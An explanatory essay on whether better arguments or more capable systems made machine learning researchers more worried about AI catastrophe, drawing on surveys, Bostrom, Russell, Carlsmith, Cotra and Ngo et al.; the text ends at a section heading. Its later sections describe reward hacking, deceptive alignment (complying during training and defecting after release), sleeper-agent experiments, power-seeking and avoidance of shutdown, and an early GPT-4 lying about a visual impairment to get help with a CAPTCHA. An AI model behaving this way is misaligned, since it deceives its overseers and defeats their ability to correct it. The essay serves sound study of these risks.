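# Why machine learning researchers became more worried about AI risk: better arguments or more capable systems

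## The question and the evidence that could answer it

Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it could lead to catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The usual argument is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a machine that plans well would have a reason to gather resources and stop people from turning it off, whatever its goal. If that goal differed from what its makers intended, and the machine were more capable than they are, they might be unable to correct the mistake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this case at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and a New Yorker profile, *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), brought it to general readers.

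Few well-known researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, expressed alarm at the time, but several did in the first half of 2023. That May, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). More recently, over half of the AI researchers in a survey described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

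By 2023 the argument was at least nine years old, so its existence cannot explain the timing. In the meantime, several authors had written new versions of it for neural networks, and companies had released systems such as ChatGPT that could do things few researchers had expected so soon. These developments came within about two years of each other, so their effects are hard to tell apart. It is also uncertain how much opinion moved in 2023, since one large survey found that concern had risen before ChatGPT existed.

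### Four explanations

One explanation is that the arguments improved. Early versions of the case described an abstract superintelligent agent pursuing a goal that its programmers had specified. Developers of modern systems instead train a neural network on data and get whatever behaviour the training produces, so a researcher could reasonably have replied that the argument was about a different kind of machine. The deep-learning restatements, most of which appeared between 2021 and 2023, answered that objection by describing how trained networks might come to pursue the wrong ends. On this view, researchers became more worried because of argument quality, meaning how well the case is reasoned and how well it fits the way developers actually build AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out to respond to objections that had accumulated since machine learning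 became the dominant approach. But Carlsmith also thought that the basic thrust of the case had stayed much the same, while acknowledging that others believed it had drifted. If Carlsmith is right, the restatements may have persuaded people mainly by putting an old point in terms they could use.

Others attribute the change to more capable systems. A capability shock is a sudden change in someone's beliefs about what AI can do, caused by seeing or using a system that exceeds their expectations. A researcher can accept every step of the argument and still feel no concern if the machines in question seem a century away. A capability shock would be enough to worry that researcher, without any new reasoning. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who rejected the dystopian picture of AI, told The New Yorker in 2015 that many of the disagreements arose from the different time scales people had in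 mind.

A third possibility is that both were needed. The arguments may have had little effect until a system made them seem relevant. But a chatbot that drafts letters and answers questions gives nobody an obvious reason to fear extinction unless they already have some account of how people might lose control of such a machine. Bengio, for example, had read and understood the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the argument years before ChatGPT came out.

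Many researchers may also have been worried all along and only later begun to say so. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described the 2023 statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. The center said the statement was meant to make severe risks easier to discuss and to create common knowledge of how many experts were worried. This reticence seems to have continued after 2023. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but expressed fear elsewhere.

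The explanation need not be the same for every researcher. A professor who had never thought about AI risk and a lab head who had worried about it for a decade could have signed the same statement on the same day.

### Splitting the risk into two factors

A little arithmetic helps to separate the effect of capable systems from the effect of arguments. A person's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by a given year is roughly the product of two numbers:

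risk by a date ≈ (chance that human-level AI exists by that date) × (conditional risk)

A person's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by a given date is roughly the probability that human-level AI arrives by then, multiplied by the conditional risk. The first number depends on the person's timeline, their estimate of when AI will reach human-level ability. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe if human-level AI exists. The product leaves out any catastrophe that weaker AI might cause, and it ignores the possibility that disaster would follow human-level AI only decades later, after the given date.

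Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that human-level AI will exist by 2050, and a 10% conditional risk, meaning the risk if it does exist. The risk by 2050 is then 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. If a new system convinces the researcher that progress is much faster than it had seemed, and the 20% becomes 60%, the risk by 2050 rises to 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. If the timeline instead stays the same, but a persuasive paper about the difficulty of controlling AI raises the conditional risk from 10% to 30%, the risk by 2050 is 0.2 × 0.3, also 6%. In both cases the researcher becomes three times as worried about the next few decades and might sign the same open letter. But a question that assumes human-level AI exists would reveal only the second change, because after the first the researcher would still answer 10%.

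Carlsmith's report breaks the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. The first is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks conferring real power, makes plans and understands its strategic situation. Carlsmith gave this 65%. The other five, each conditional on the ones before, concern the incentives to build such AI, the difficulty of making it safe, whether some of it would seek power, whether humanity would lose control for good, and whether that would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5%, so the probabilities of the five later premises must multiply to about 8%. In May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. A shorter timeline alone could not have produced that figure, because certainty about the first premise would raise the total only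 to about 8%. At least one of the later probabilities must have risen too, unless Carlsmith had started to count routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out.

Public statements about extinction risk from AI are rarely detailed, and the estimates collected in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) are easy to misread when compared. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but named no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because AI powerful enough to cause extinction would have to arrive first, Williams's figure implies at least a 70% chance, under the same condition, that it arrives within three years. Irving's figure is compatible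 with almost any timeline.

The split is imperfect because a more capable system can also change the conditional risk. While human-level AI seemed remote, researchers could assume that it would depend on methods not yet invented, and that safety techniques would have to wait for those methods. Bengio recalled thinking along these lines in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. That assumption weakens when scaling up existing methods produces a chatbot surprisingly close to human ability. Human-level AI may turn out to be another trained network, and nobody knows how to guarantee that such a network will stay under control. The conditional risk therefore rises even though nobody has offered a new argument. A shorter timeline also leaves less time to solve the control problem.

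Someone who watches a chatbot follow instructions sensibly might also expect human-level AI sooner but lower their estimate of conditional risk, because control looks easier than Bostrom feared. Arguments can change timelines as well. A reader convinced that AI will soon do most AI research has a reason to expect human-level AI earlier. A rise in conditional risk therefore supports the better-arguments explanation but doesn't establish it.

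### The AI Impacts survey and the order of events

Much of the evidence about the field as a whole comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts carried out in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group writes to authors who have recently published at leading AI venues, two of them at first and six from 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the invitation avoids any mention of risk, respondents receive payment, and each person answers a random selection of almost identical questions from round to round. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, or 17% and 15% of those contacted. The recurring questions include:

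- when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers
- when the full automation of labor will be feasible, meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation
- how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity in the long run, assuming that it exists
- how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with the present

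From 2022 the survey has also included direct questions about the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar loss of power.

These questions measure some kinds of worry better than others. The one about the long-run effects of HLMI measures something close to conditional risk. Two of the three extinction questions set no deadline, and the third, which AI Impacts added in 2023, sets one of 100 years. A researcher who is sure that HLMI will arrive this century, and who moves the expected date from 2060 to 2045, has little reason to change any of these answers. The answers could therefore stay stable while fear about the next twenty years rose sharply. The safety question can better reflect urgency, but respondents compare the priority they want with the priority they see at the time, and the priority they see can change between rounds. Each round also draws on a new list of authors,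 so an average can shift because newcomers joined the field, even if nobody changed their mind.

This chronology uses four releases as reference points. In May 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks after seeing a few written examples. In April 2022, Google announced PaLM, a larger model with stronger results on multi-step reasoning. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The 2022 survey ran from 12 June to 3 August, beginning about two months after PaLM and ending well before ChatGPT. The 2023 survey ran from 5 to 24 October, seven months after GPT-4.

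### What each explanation predicts

If better arguments caused the concern, it should have started to grow as the deep-learning restatements of those arguments circulated, from 2021 onwards. It should have grown most among people who read them, and it should not have jumped when companies released products. If capability shocks caused the concern, it should have jumped after impressive releases, even among researchers who had read nothing about AI risk, and timelines should have shortened at the same time. Stronger systems should later have raised concern again if they were also surprising. But the shock would have come at different times for different people. GPT-3 or PaLM may have surprised someone who followed language models closely, so a rise in concern by the summer of 2022 does not rule out capability as the cause.

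The combined explanation also predicts that concern rose after the releases, but among people who already knew the arguments, and it gives no reason to expect newer versions of the arguments to be more persuasive than older ones. If researchers were only disclosing what they already thought, public statements should cluster around resignations and joint letters while answers to anonymous surveys stay level. Answers to the extinction questions could also stay level if capability shocks worked only by shortening timelines. In that case, the dates given in answer to the timeline questions should move closer after a shock, whereas disclosure alone should not change them.

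Researchers' own accounts are a different kind of evidence. A researcher who has publicly said that they became much more worried might name a paper or a conversation and the step in the reasoning that they had previously missed, which would point to better arguments. Naming a system would point to capability, and describing an old argument that suddenly seemed pressing would point to a combination of the two. People who had been worried for years should be able to say so, ideally with a letter or a colleague to confirm it. One person can fit more than one pattern. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes Hinton as saying in May 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was decades away and no longer did. TechSpot's *Artificial intelligence pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google over risks of emerging tech* quotes a post in which he also said that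 he had left the company so that he could speak about the dangers without having to consider the effect on Google. Such accounts probably overstate the role of capability, since the launch of ChatGPT is much easier to remember and cite than a gradual change of mind over several papers. What people wrote at the time deserves more weight than what they recalled afterwards.

Persuasion trials come closest to a controlled test because the experimenter decides who reads what. If argument quality matters most, people who read a good restatement of the argument should end up more worried than people who read an older version or an unrelated text, and the difference should last. If capability matters most, reading should have little effect and a demonstration of an unexpectedly capable system should have more. A proper test of the combined explanation would need four groups, given the argument, the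 demonstration, both or neither. If the argument alone raised the average estimate of risk by one percentage point and the demonstration alone raised it by two, the two together should raise it by clearly more than three. If disclosure is the explanation, private estimates should hardly move, but participants should become more willing to speak publicly once they learn how many colleagues share their concern.

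No one can now run such a trial on researchers as they were in 2021. Participants today have used chatbots for years, so an argument that changes their minds supports the first explanation and the combined one equally. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are also unrepresentative of AI researchers, most of whom had not sought out the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares an audience's answers from before and after an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%.

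## 2014 to 2021: the arguments were known and mostly set aside

Machine learning researchers could easily find the case for catastrophic AI risk long before ChatGPT. Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had both set it out by the end of 2014. The 2009 edition of a standard AI textbook that Russell co-wrote already mentioned two earlier proponents, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, as a reader pointed out in the online discussion *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*.

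### The argument in Bostrom and Russell

*Superintelligence* builds on two claims from an earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its ultimate goal could be, so a machine would not come to care about people simply by becoming more intelligent. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, such as gathering resources and staying switched on.

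Russell's version is shorter and starts from the way AI researchers describe their own work. In November 2014, Russell published it in *Of Myths and Moonshine*, a contribution to a debate on the website Edge.org. The worry has nothing to do with machines becoming conscious. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system chooses the actions that it expects to score best on some measure of success, which Russell calls a utility function.
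2. That measure may not match human values, because people find it very hard to pin down what they value.
3. A sufficiently capable system will protect its own existence and acquire resources, since both help it to score well.
4. The better the system is at making decisions, the more thoroughly it will bring about whatever the measure rewards, including results that nobody wanted.

Russell explained the last step in terms of optimisation. Suppose a system can adjust *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them. Nothing in the objective keeps the other *n* − *k* variables near their present values, so the system will push one of them to an extreme if doing so raises the score even slightly. A machine built to maximise a farm's wheat harvest would drain the local river for one more sack of grain, unless its objective also covered the river. Russell wrote that "you get exactly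 what you ask for, not what you want," and compared this to the story of King Midas.

Both versions assumed that a machine would have a definite goal and make plans to achieve it. Russell also assumed that people would write the goal down, since his original wording, quoted in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, describes the utility function as presumably "specified by the human designer". (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded.) Russell later called this approach the standard model of AI, and in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* summed it up as people defining the objectives and the machine doing the rest.

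A route planner that minimises distance or travel time fits this description, as does a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. The image classifiers and translation programs of 2014 fit it badly. Their developers specified an objective for training, but the finished networks only labelled pictures or translated sentences, and made no plans to reach a goal in the world.

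### Where opinion stood in 2016 and 2019

Opinion was already divided before *Superintelligence* came out. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2012–2013 survey of four groups of experts, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote that some people were worried about superintelligent AI, while others ignored the issue or considered it science fiction.

The first AI Impacts survey gives a better measure of opinion within machine learning. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers that 352 researchers, 21% of those contacted, gave in May and June 2016. The median respondent thought that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), if it existed, would have a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run effect on humanity (such as human extinction). The mean was 9%, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The median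 chances of an extremely good outcome and a good one were 20% and 25%. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. Of the respondents, 49% wanted society to give safety research more priority than it did, a share that had grown considerably by 2022.

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), some respondents also read a summary of Russell's argument and answered questions about it. About 70% said that it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But 63% thought that working on the problem at that time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable.

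The survey took place about two months after AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Of the researchers asked, 67% said that progress in their field had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first. No earlier survey asked the same questions, so nobody can tell whether AlphaGo raised concern, but it clearly didn't make the problem seem urgent to most researchers.

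Three years later, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. Most of the answers were collected in September and October 2019, before GPT-3. The fall from 5% is weak evidence that concern had declined, because the 2019 survey changed the definition of HLMI. For most respondents, it now meant machines that could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts warns that, for this reason, much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own. Zhang and colleagues also put the answers on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is good on balance. The average was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, and the difference was not statistically significant.

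Timelines hardly changed either. The 50% date for HLMI was 2060, and Zhang and colleagues got 2058 when they reanalysed the 2016 answers by the same method. Among the 49 people who answered in both years, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the shift could be due to chance.

Yet between 2016 and 2019, researchers' expected dates for 13 out of 18 AI milestones moved closer, although the statistical significance of the changes depended on the test. The year by which they gave AI a 50% chance of writing a New York Times bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may reflect advances in language processing based on transformers, the type of neural network later used in ChatGPT. At least before GPT-3, researchers could be impressed by progress on particular tasks without expecting human-level AI any sooner or worrying more about its effects.

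### How someone could accept a 5% risk and carry on

The 5% risk of something as bad as human extinction was less urgent than it sounds, because it was conditional on HLMI being built and had no deadline. In the combined 2016 forecast, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. A researcher who shared that forecast and put the conditional risk at 5% would therefore put the risk of catastrophe at about 0.5% (0.1 × 0.05) by 2025 and 2.5% by 2061. The median respondent was six years into a career and could expect to have retired by then.

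Many researchers may also have assumed that somebody would solve the problem in time. Only a third of those who read Russell's argument thought the problem was harder than other problems in AI, and about a quarter thought it was easier.

The 5% may not have meant much. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, and a small number for the last outcome might show only that they were reluctant to write zero. AI Impacts thought the result deserved special notice, but acknowledged that it could be a misuse of small probabilities.

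People can also want society to do more about a risk without working on it themselves. In the discussion below *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), one practitioner agreed that useful safety research was probably already under way, but was working on applications instead, mainly because "it's the job I can do".

### The reasons for waiting

The most common public objection was that human-level AI was a long way off. In 2014 the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested that it might take centuries. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said in March 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review called *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*.

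Russell co-wrote a rebuttal, which the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem* quotes. The rebuttal cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that something is impossible, but it isn't evidence that human-level AI was close.

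Other researchers thought the public overestimated what existing systems could do. In the 2016 survey, 74 researchers answered a question about what people who worried about AI had misunderstood, though the wording invited sceptical answers. Thirteen said that people underestimated how far away general AI was at the current rate of progress, and ten said that people overestimated the state of the art. Eleven objected to the idea that AI would control people or come into conflict with them. Those eleven disagreed with the argument itself, so a more capable system would not necessarily have answered their objection.

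Yudkowsky found a similar mixture of reasons in articles by the heads of AI laboratories. The heads did not know how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly equivalent to human-level AI, with the tools they had. They knew how much tedious work went into every impressive result. They also used AI systems all the time and saw how little common sense the systems had. Yudkowsky was summarising people he disagreed with, but the survey answers suggest his summary was fair.

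Many also thought it was too early for safety research, because nobody knew how human-level AI would be designed and methods for controlling it might turn out to be useless. Russell replied that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start preparing at once. Yudkowsky added that there was already work to do and cited several research agendas. One was a 2016 paper whose authors included Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback.

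Except for the doubts about conflict and control, these objections depended on the state of the technology, so a much more capable system could weaken them even if nobody improved the argument. People who already knew the argument could therefore still change their minds, including Bengio, who read Russell's book *Human Compatible* in 2019.

### Would anything set off the alarm?

Yudkowsky doubted that any event would bring researchers to act together in time. His essay begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argued that people are afraid of looking foolish, so they try to seem calm while they check how others are reacting, and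 everyone else's calm then reassures them. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will be embarrassed to leave.

Yudkowsky expected no equivalent of a fire alarm for AGI, partly because even inventors can fail to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. Yudkowsky also thought that people who were confident AGI was far off had little basis for their confidence. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panelists to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers.

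As further evidence, he cited the 2016 survey, in which respondents asked about the full automation of labor gave dates more than 75 years later than those asked about HLMI. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the first group had already estimated dates for several occupations, which may have pushed their final answer later.

Others thought there would be a useful warning. Etzioni argued in 2020 that certain milestones would work like canaries in a coal mine, showing that human-level AI was near while there was still time to respond.

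Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, disagreed with Yudkowsky for a different reason. In *Beyond Fire Alarms*, Grace (2021) accepted that embarrassment makes people slower to react to danger, but denied that they need an alarm to overcome it. People often ignore real fire alarms, and scientists became worried about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA without any single event that settled the matter. In Grace's account, one person mentions a faint smell of smoke, another agrees, and each remark makes it easier to say something slightly more alarmed. Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's personal judgment also helps, because telling a colleague to look at GPT-3 is less embarrassing than saying that AI seems scary.

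A reader of the LessWrong version of *Beyond fire alarms* replied that alarms could be rare, and that their rarity could still be a serious problem because groups would have no reliable way to establish common knowledge. People acted on ozone depletion without an alarm, but that doesn't show they will always act soon enough.

The two essays make different predictions about the years that followed:

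| | Yudkowsky | Grace |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive event before AGI | There will be none, because people will be able to dispute every sign. | There may or may not be one, and people don't need it. |
| The course of concern | Uncertainty stays much the same until very near the end, when blatant signs might make it acceptable to say that AGI is 10 or 15 years away. | Concern builds up as evidence accumulates and people discuss it, though more slowly than it should. |
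| Prominent researchers | Some sceptics become unnerved, but heads of major laboratories go on dismissing the danger. | A few people speak early and risk embarrassment, which makes it easier for others to follow. |
| People who put off safety work | Most keep putting it off, even after new warning signs. | They can join in at different points as concern grows. |

If many individual researchers became worried after an impressive product, that would fit Grace's account best, but it would not refute Yudkowsky's main claim. Refuting his claim would require almost everyone in the field to agree, before AGI existed, that it was close and that the time to act had come. A long period in which systems became much stronger while concern stayed level would be evidence against Grace's account.

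Leading scientists had said they would believe AGI was imminent once an AI seemed really intelligent in conversation. Yudkowsky also predicted that any system able to impress them this way would already be AGI. Grace expected the most alarm-like events to be social ones. She argued that people could more easily worry without relying on their own judgment when a famous scientist such as Stephen Hawking called AI a problem than after a technical result like AlphaGo.

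## 2021 to 2023: the risk argument rewritten for deep learning

Russell assumed that designers write down a machine's goal. This assumption fit poorly with the most impressive AI systems of 2021, which included large neural networks such as GPT-3. Between April 2021 and August 2022, several authors rewrote the case for catastrophic risk with such systems in mind.

### What the new versions left out

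In his 2021 report for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith chose not to rely on the idea that an AI maximises a utility function. The first of the report's six premises concerns only what a system can do, so it could apply to a trained network even if nobody had specified a goal for the network.

Carlsmith also gave less weight to an older scenario in which an AI rapidly improves itself until a single system dominates the world. Humanity could instead lose control through the combined effect of many systems. His premise about safety is that it will be much harder to build a system that would avoid seeking power in unintended ways on every input it meets after release than to build one that would seek power this way on some inputs but looks good enough to release anyway.

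The report kept the claim that a power-seeking AI, unlike an ordinary accident, would work against people's attempts to stop it. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. Carlsmith was less persuaded by the popular analogy that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, while people will control much of how they build AI.

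In July 2022, Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, made the argument more concrete by telling the story of one training run. An imaginary company called Magma trains a network called Alex on many difficult tasks, from programming to forecasting, and uses people's ratings and other measures of performance as the reward. Cotra argued that AI would be more likely than not to take over if three assumptions held:

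- Companies race to train the most powerful models they can.
- This method of training keeps working as the models and tasks grow, until the models can advance science on their own.
- Companies work hard on everyday safety but take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

Cotra found the second assumption plausible. She adopted the other two, without claiming they were true, to show what would happen if no one made a special effort to prevent it. Her conclusion therefore describes the risk if all three assumptions hold.

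The people Cotra hoped to persuade included at least a few machine learning researchers she had spoken to who thought her scenario was much more likely than she did. But they also thought it was much less likely than she did to produce AI that seeks power. A more impressive chatbot would not necessarily have changed their minds, because they doubted the danger more than they doubted the technology's progress.

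### From human feedback to power-seeking

The fullest technical restatement was *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. The alignment problem is the challenge of making AI systems pursue goals that match human values or interests. Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, posted the first version of the paper in August 2022, and two machine learning researchers, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, co-authored the later versions. The paper objected that most earlier writing relied on abstract concepts from classical AI, and that the exceptions, including Cotra's post and an earlier report by Ngo, were very informal and engaged little with research on deep learning.

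They assume that developers will build AGI with an extension of the methods behind GPT-4. In the first stage, pretraining, a large network learns to predict parts of its data, such as the next word in a text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge the network's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and further training pushes the network towards outputs that the second model scores highly.

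Human feedback rewards what evaluators approve of, and people sometimes approve of things they would reject if they understood them better. Researchers call a reward misspecified when it fails to match what the designer wants, and they call it reward hacking when a system exploits the mismatch. In a 2017 experiment, developers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping to the evaluators. Language models have also produced text that got very high scores from the learned reward and low scores from human raters.

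In Russell's version, the mismatch arose because people find it hard to write down what they value. In this version, judges' mistakes are enough to cause it, even if nobody writes those values down. The evidence is also strong, since the failures happened during real training.

**A model that understands its situation can exploit errors selectively.** Careful supervisors might catch most reward hacking, but Ngo and colleagues expect that to become harder as models acquire what Cotra called situational awareness. A model has this ability, which does not imply consciousness, if it can apply general knowledge to its own circumstances, such as how its developers train it and which behaviour they are looking for. It could then behave well most of the time and exploit its supervisors' mistakes only where it predicts that they won't notice. Cotra called a similar strategy "playing the training game".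 Supervisors who penalise whatever they catch may teach the model to misbehave more subtly.

Bostrom had warned that an AI might behave well only while it was weak, but Russell's short argument had no equivalent warning. The new version gives a reason to expect this behavior from ordinary training, and much of its evidence comes from GPT-4. Earlier tests that asked language models about their own design and training were inconclusive, but GPT-4 answered 85% of the same questions correctly. An early version of GPT-4 also reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot, then told a person that it had a visual impairment and so needed help with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out machines.

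These results show that models have some of the knowledge they would need to covertly exploit their own training, but not that any model did so. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the prompts encouraged the models to reason about themselves. The closest precedent they cite is a simulation in which digital organisms evolved to suppress an unwanted behaviour while researchers were testing them and resume it afterwards.

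**Learned goals may generalise in unintended ways.** Russell's argument started from a machine with a goal, whereas Ngo and colleagues have to explain where the goal comes from. They describe a model as planning towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Training could produce such planning without a programmer specifying the goal, because planning is often an efficient way to do well at a task.

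A system could still learn the wrong goal even if its reward was accurate. In a simple game, researchers rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers supplied more keys than boxes, the agent kept competently collecting keys it had no use for. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent in new circumstances but pursues something its designers didn't intend. Making the agent better at predicting the results of its actions could make the problem worse, because it would pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

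An urge to collect keys threatens nobody, so the argument also needs goals that apply over long periods and on a large scale. The main example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that developers trained to follow instructions in English and that then followed instructions in French. It seems to have learned something broader than its training required. Ngo and colleagues give three reasons why a broad goal might be a bad one:

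- Evaluators may make the same mistake repeatedly, so that a model learns to be convincing when they wanted it to be truthful.
- A model may learn to care about the feedback mechanism itself, such as the number that a supervisor records.
- Some things, such as acquiring resources, may accompany reward on so many tasks that the model comes to pursue them for their own sake.

The evidence is weakest here. Networks have learned to plan routes without being designed to, and the chess program AlphaZero learned human concepts such as king safety. But Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how much existing networks of the relevant kind plan towards goals. They expect such planning to become much more common, and their argument depends on this.

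**Many goals favour gaining power.** This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, almost unchanged, but with a theorem to support it. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state of the world as its average value across a wide range of reward functions. In simplified form:

power(*s*) = average of *V*ᵣ(*s*) over many reward functions *r*

Here *V*ᵣ(*s*) is the reward an agent could expect to collect from state *s* onwards if *r* were its reward function. A switched-off agent can do very little, so being switched off is a low-power state. Turner and colleagues proved that, in a wide class of environments, the best strategies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to lead to high-power states. Training doesn't choose goals at random or produce perfect strategies, so the theorem can't show what a particular network will do, although later work extended it to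 some imperfect agents.

Ngo and colleagues also cite a study in which larger language models, and models with more RLHF, gave questionnaire answers that expressed a stronger desire to acquire resources and avoid changes to their goals. Such answers are much weaker evidence of a desire than actions would be.

### How a bad goal could survive training

Ngo and colleagues argue that deceptive alignment could keep developers from noticing power-seeking and training it away. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training mainly because good behaviour helps it reach some other goal later. The paper illustrates the idea with a diagram by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley.

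Suppose developers reward action *a*, but the model has learned a goal that favours action *b*. If the model considers only the next step, it chooses *b*, receives a low reward, and training alters it until it chooses *a*. But if it plans further ahead and understands that it is in training, it can choose *a* from the start. Training then puts no pressure on its goal to change, and the model can switch to *b* after release.

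Some invented numbers show the incentive to wait. Suppose each *b* is worth one point to the model and each *a* is worth nothing, and that training lasts 100 steps, with 10,000 steps afterwards. A model that chooses *b* immediately might collect a few points before training removes its goal, while one that waits until training ends collects 10,000. By the end of training both models choose *a*, so the developers can't tell from good behaviour which kind they have.

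The strongest evidence appeared in 2024, when Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well when the date in the prompt indicated training and badly when it indicated deployment. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived safety training. But the researchers had trained it in deliberately, so the experiment shows that such behaviour can persist, but not whether it would arise on its own.

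Ngo and colleagues are least specific about how misaligned AGI would gain control. It might persuade people to hand over more and more decisions, or it might design new weapons. They think the details are inherently hard to predict, and that the risk is unacceptable even if nobody can identify the exact route.

### The argument changed along with the systems

The first version, posted on online forums as *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, divided the story into three phases of training. It predated ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it lacked the 85% result and the CAPTCHA incident. Later versions added both, along with studies showing that models trained on human feedback tend to agree with a user's stated views. The latest version also cites Hubinger's experiment.

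Ngo and colleagues also revised their timeline for AGI. Their September 2023 abstract said that AGI might surpass human capabilities "in coming decades". The version for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, changed this to "in coming years or decades" (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024).

These revisions make it harder to separate the effect of better arguments from the effect of more capable systems. A researcher who found the 2024 paper more persuasive than the 2022 one might have been responding to evidence that only a more capable system could provide.

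### Why an engineer might listen to a thought experiment

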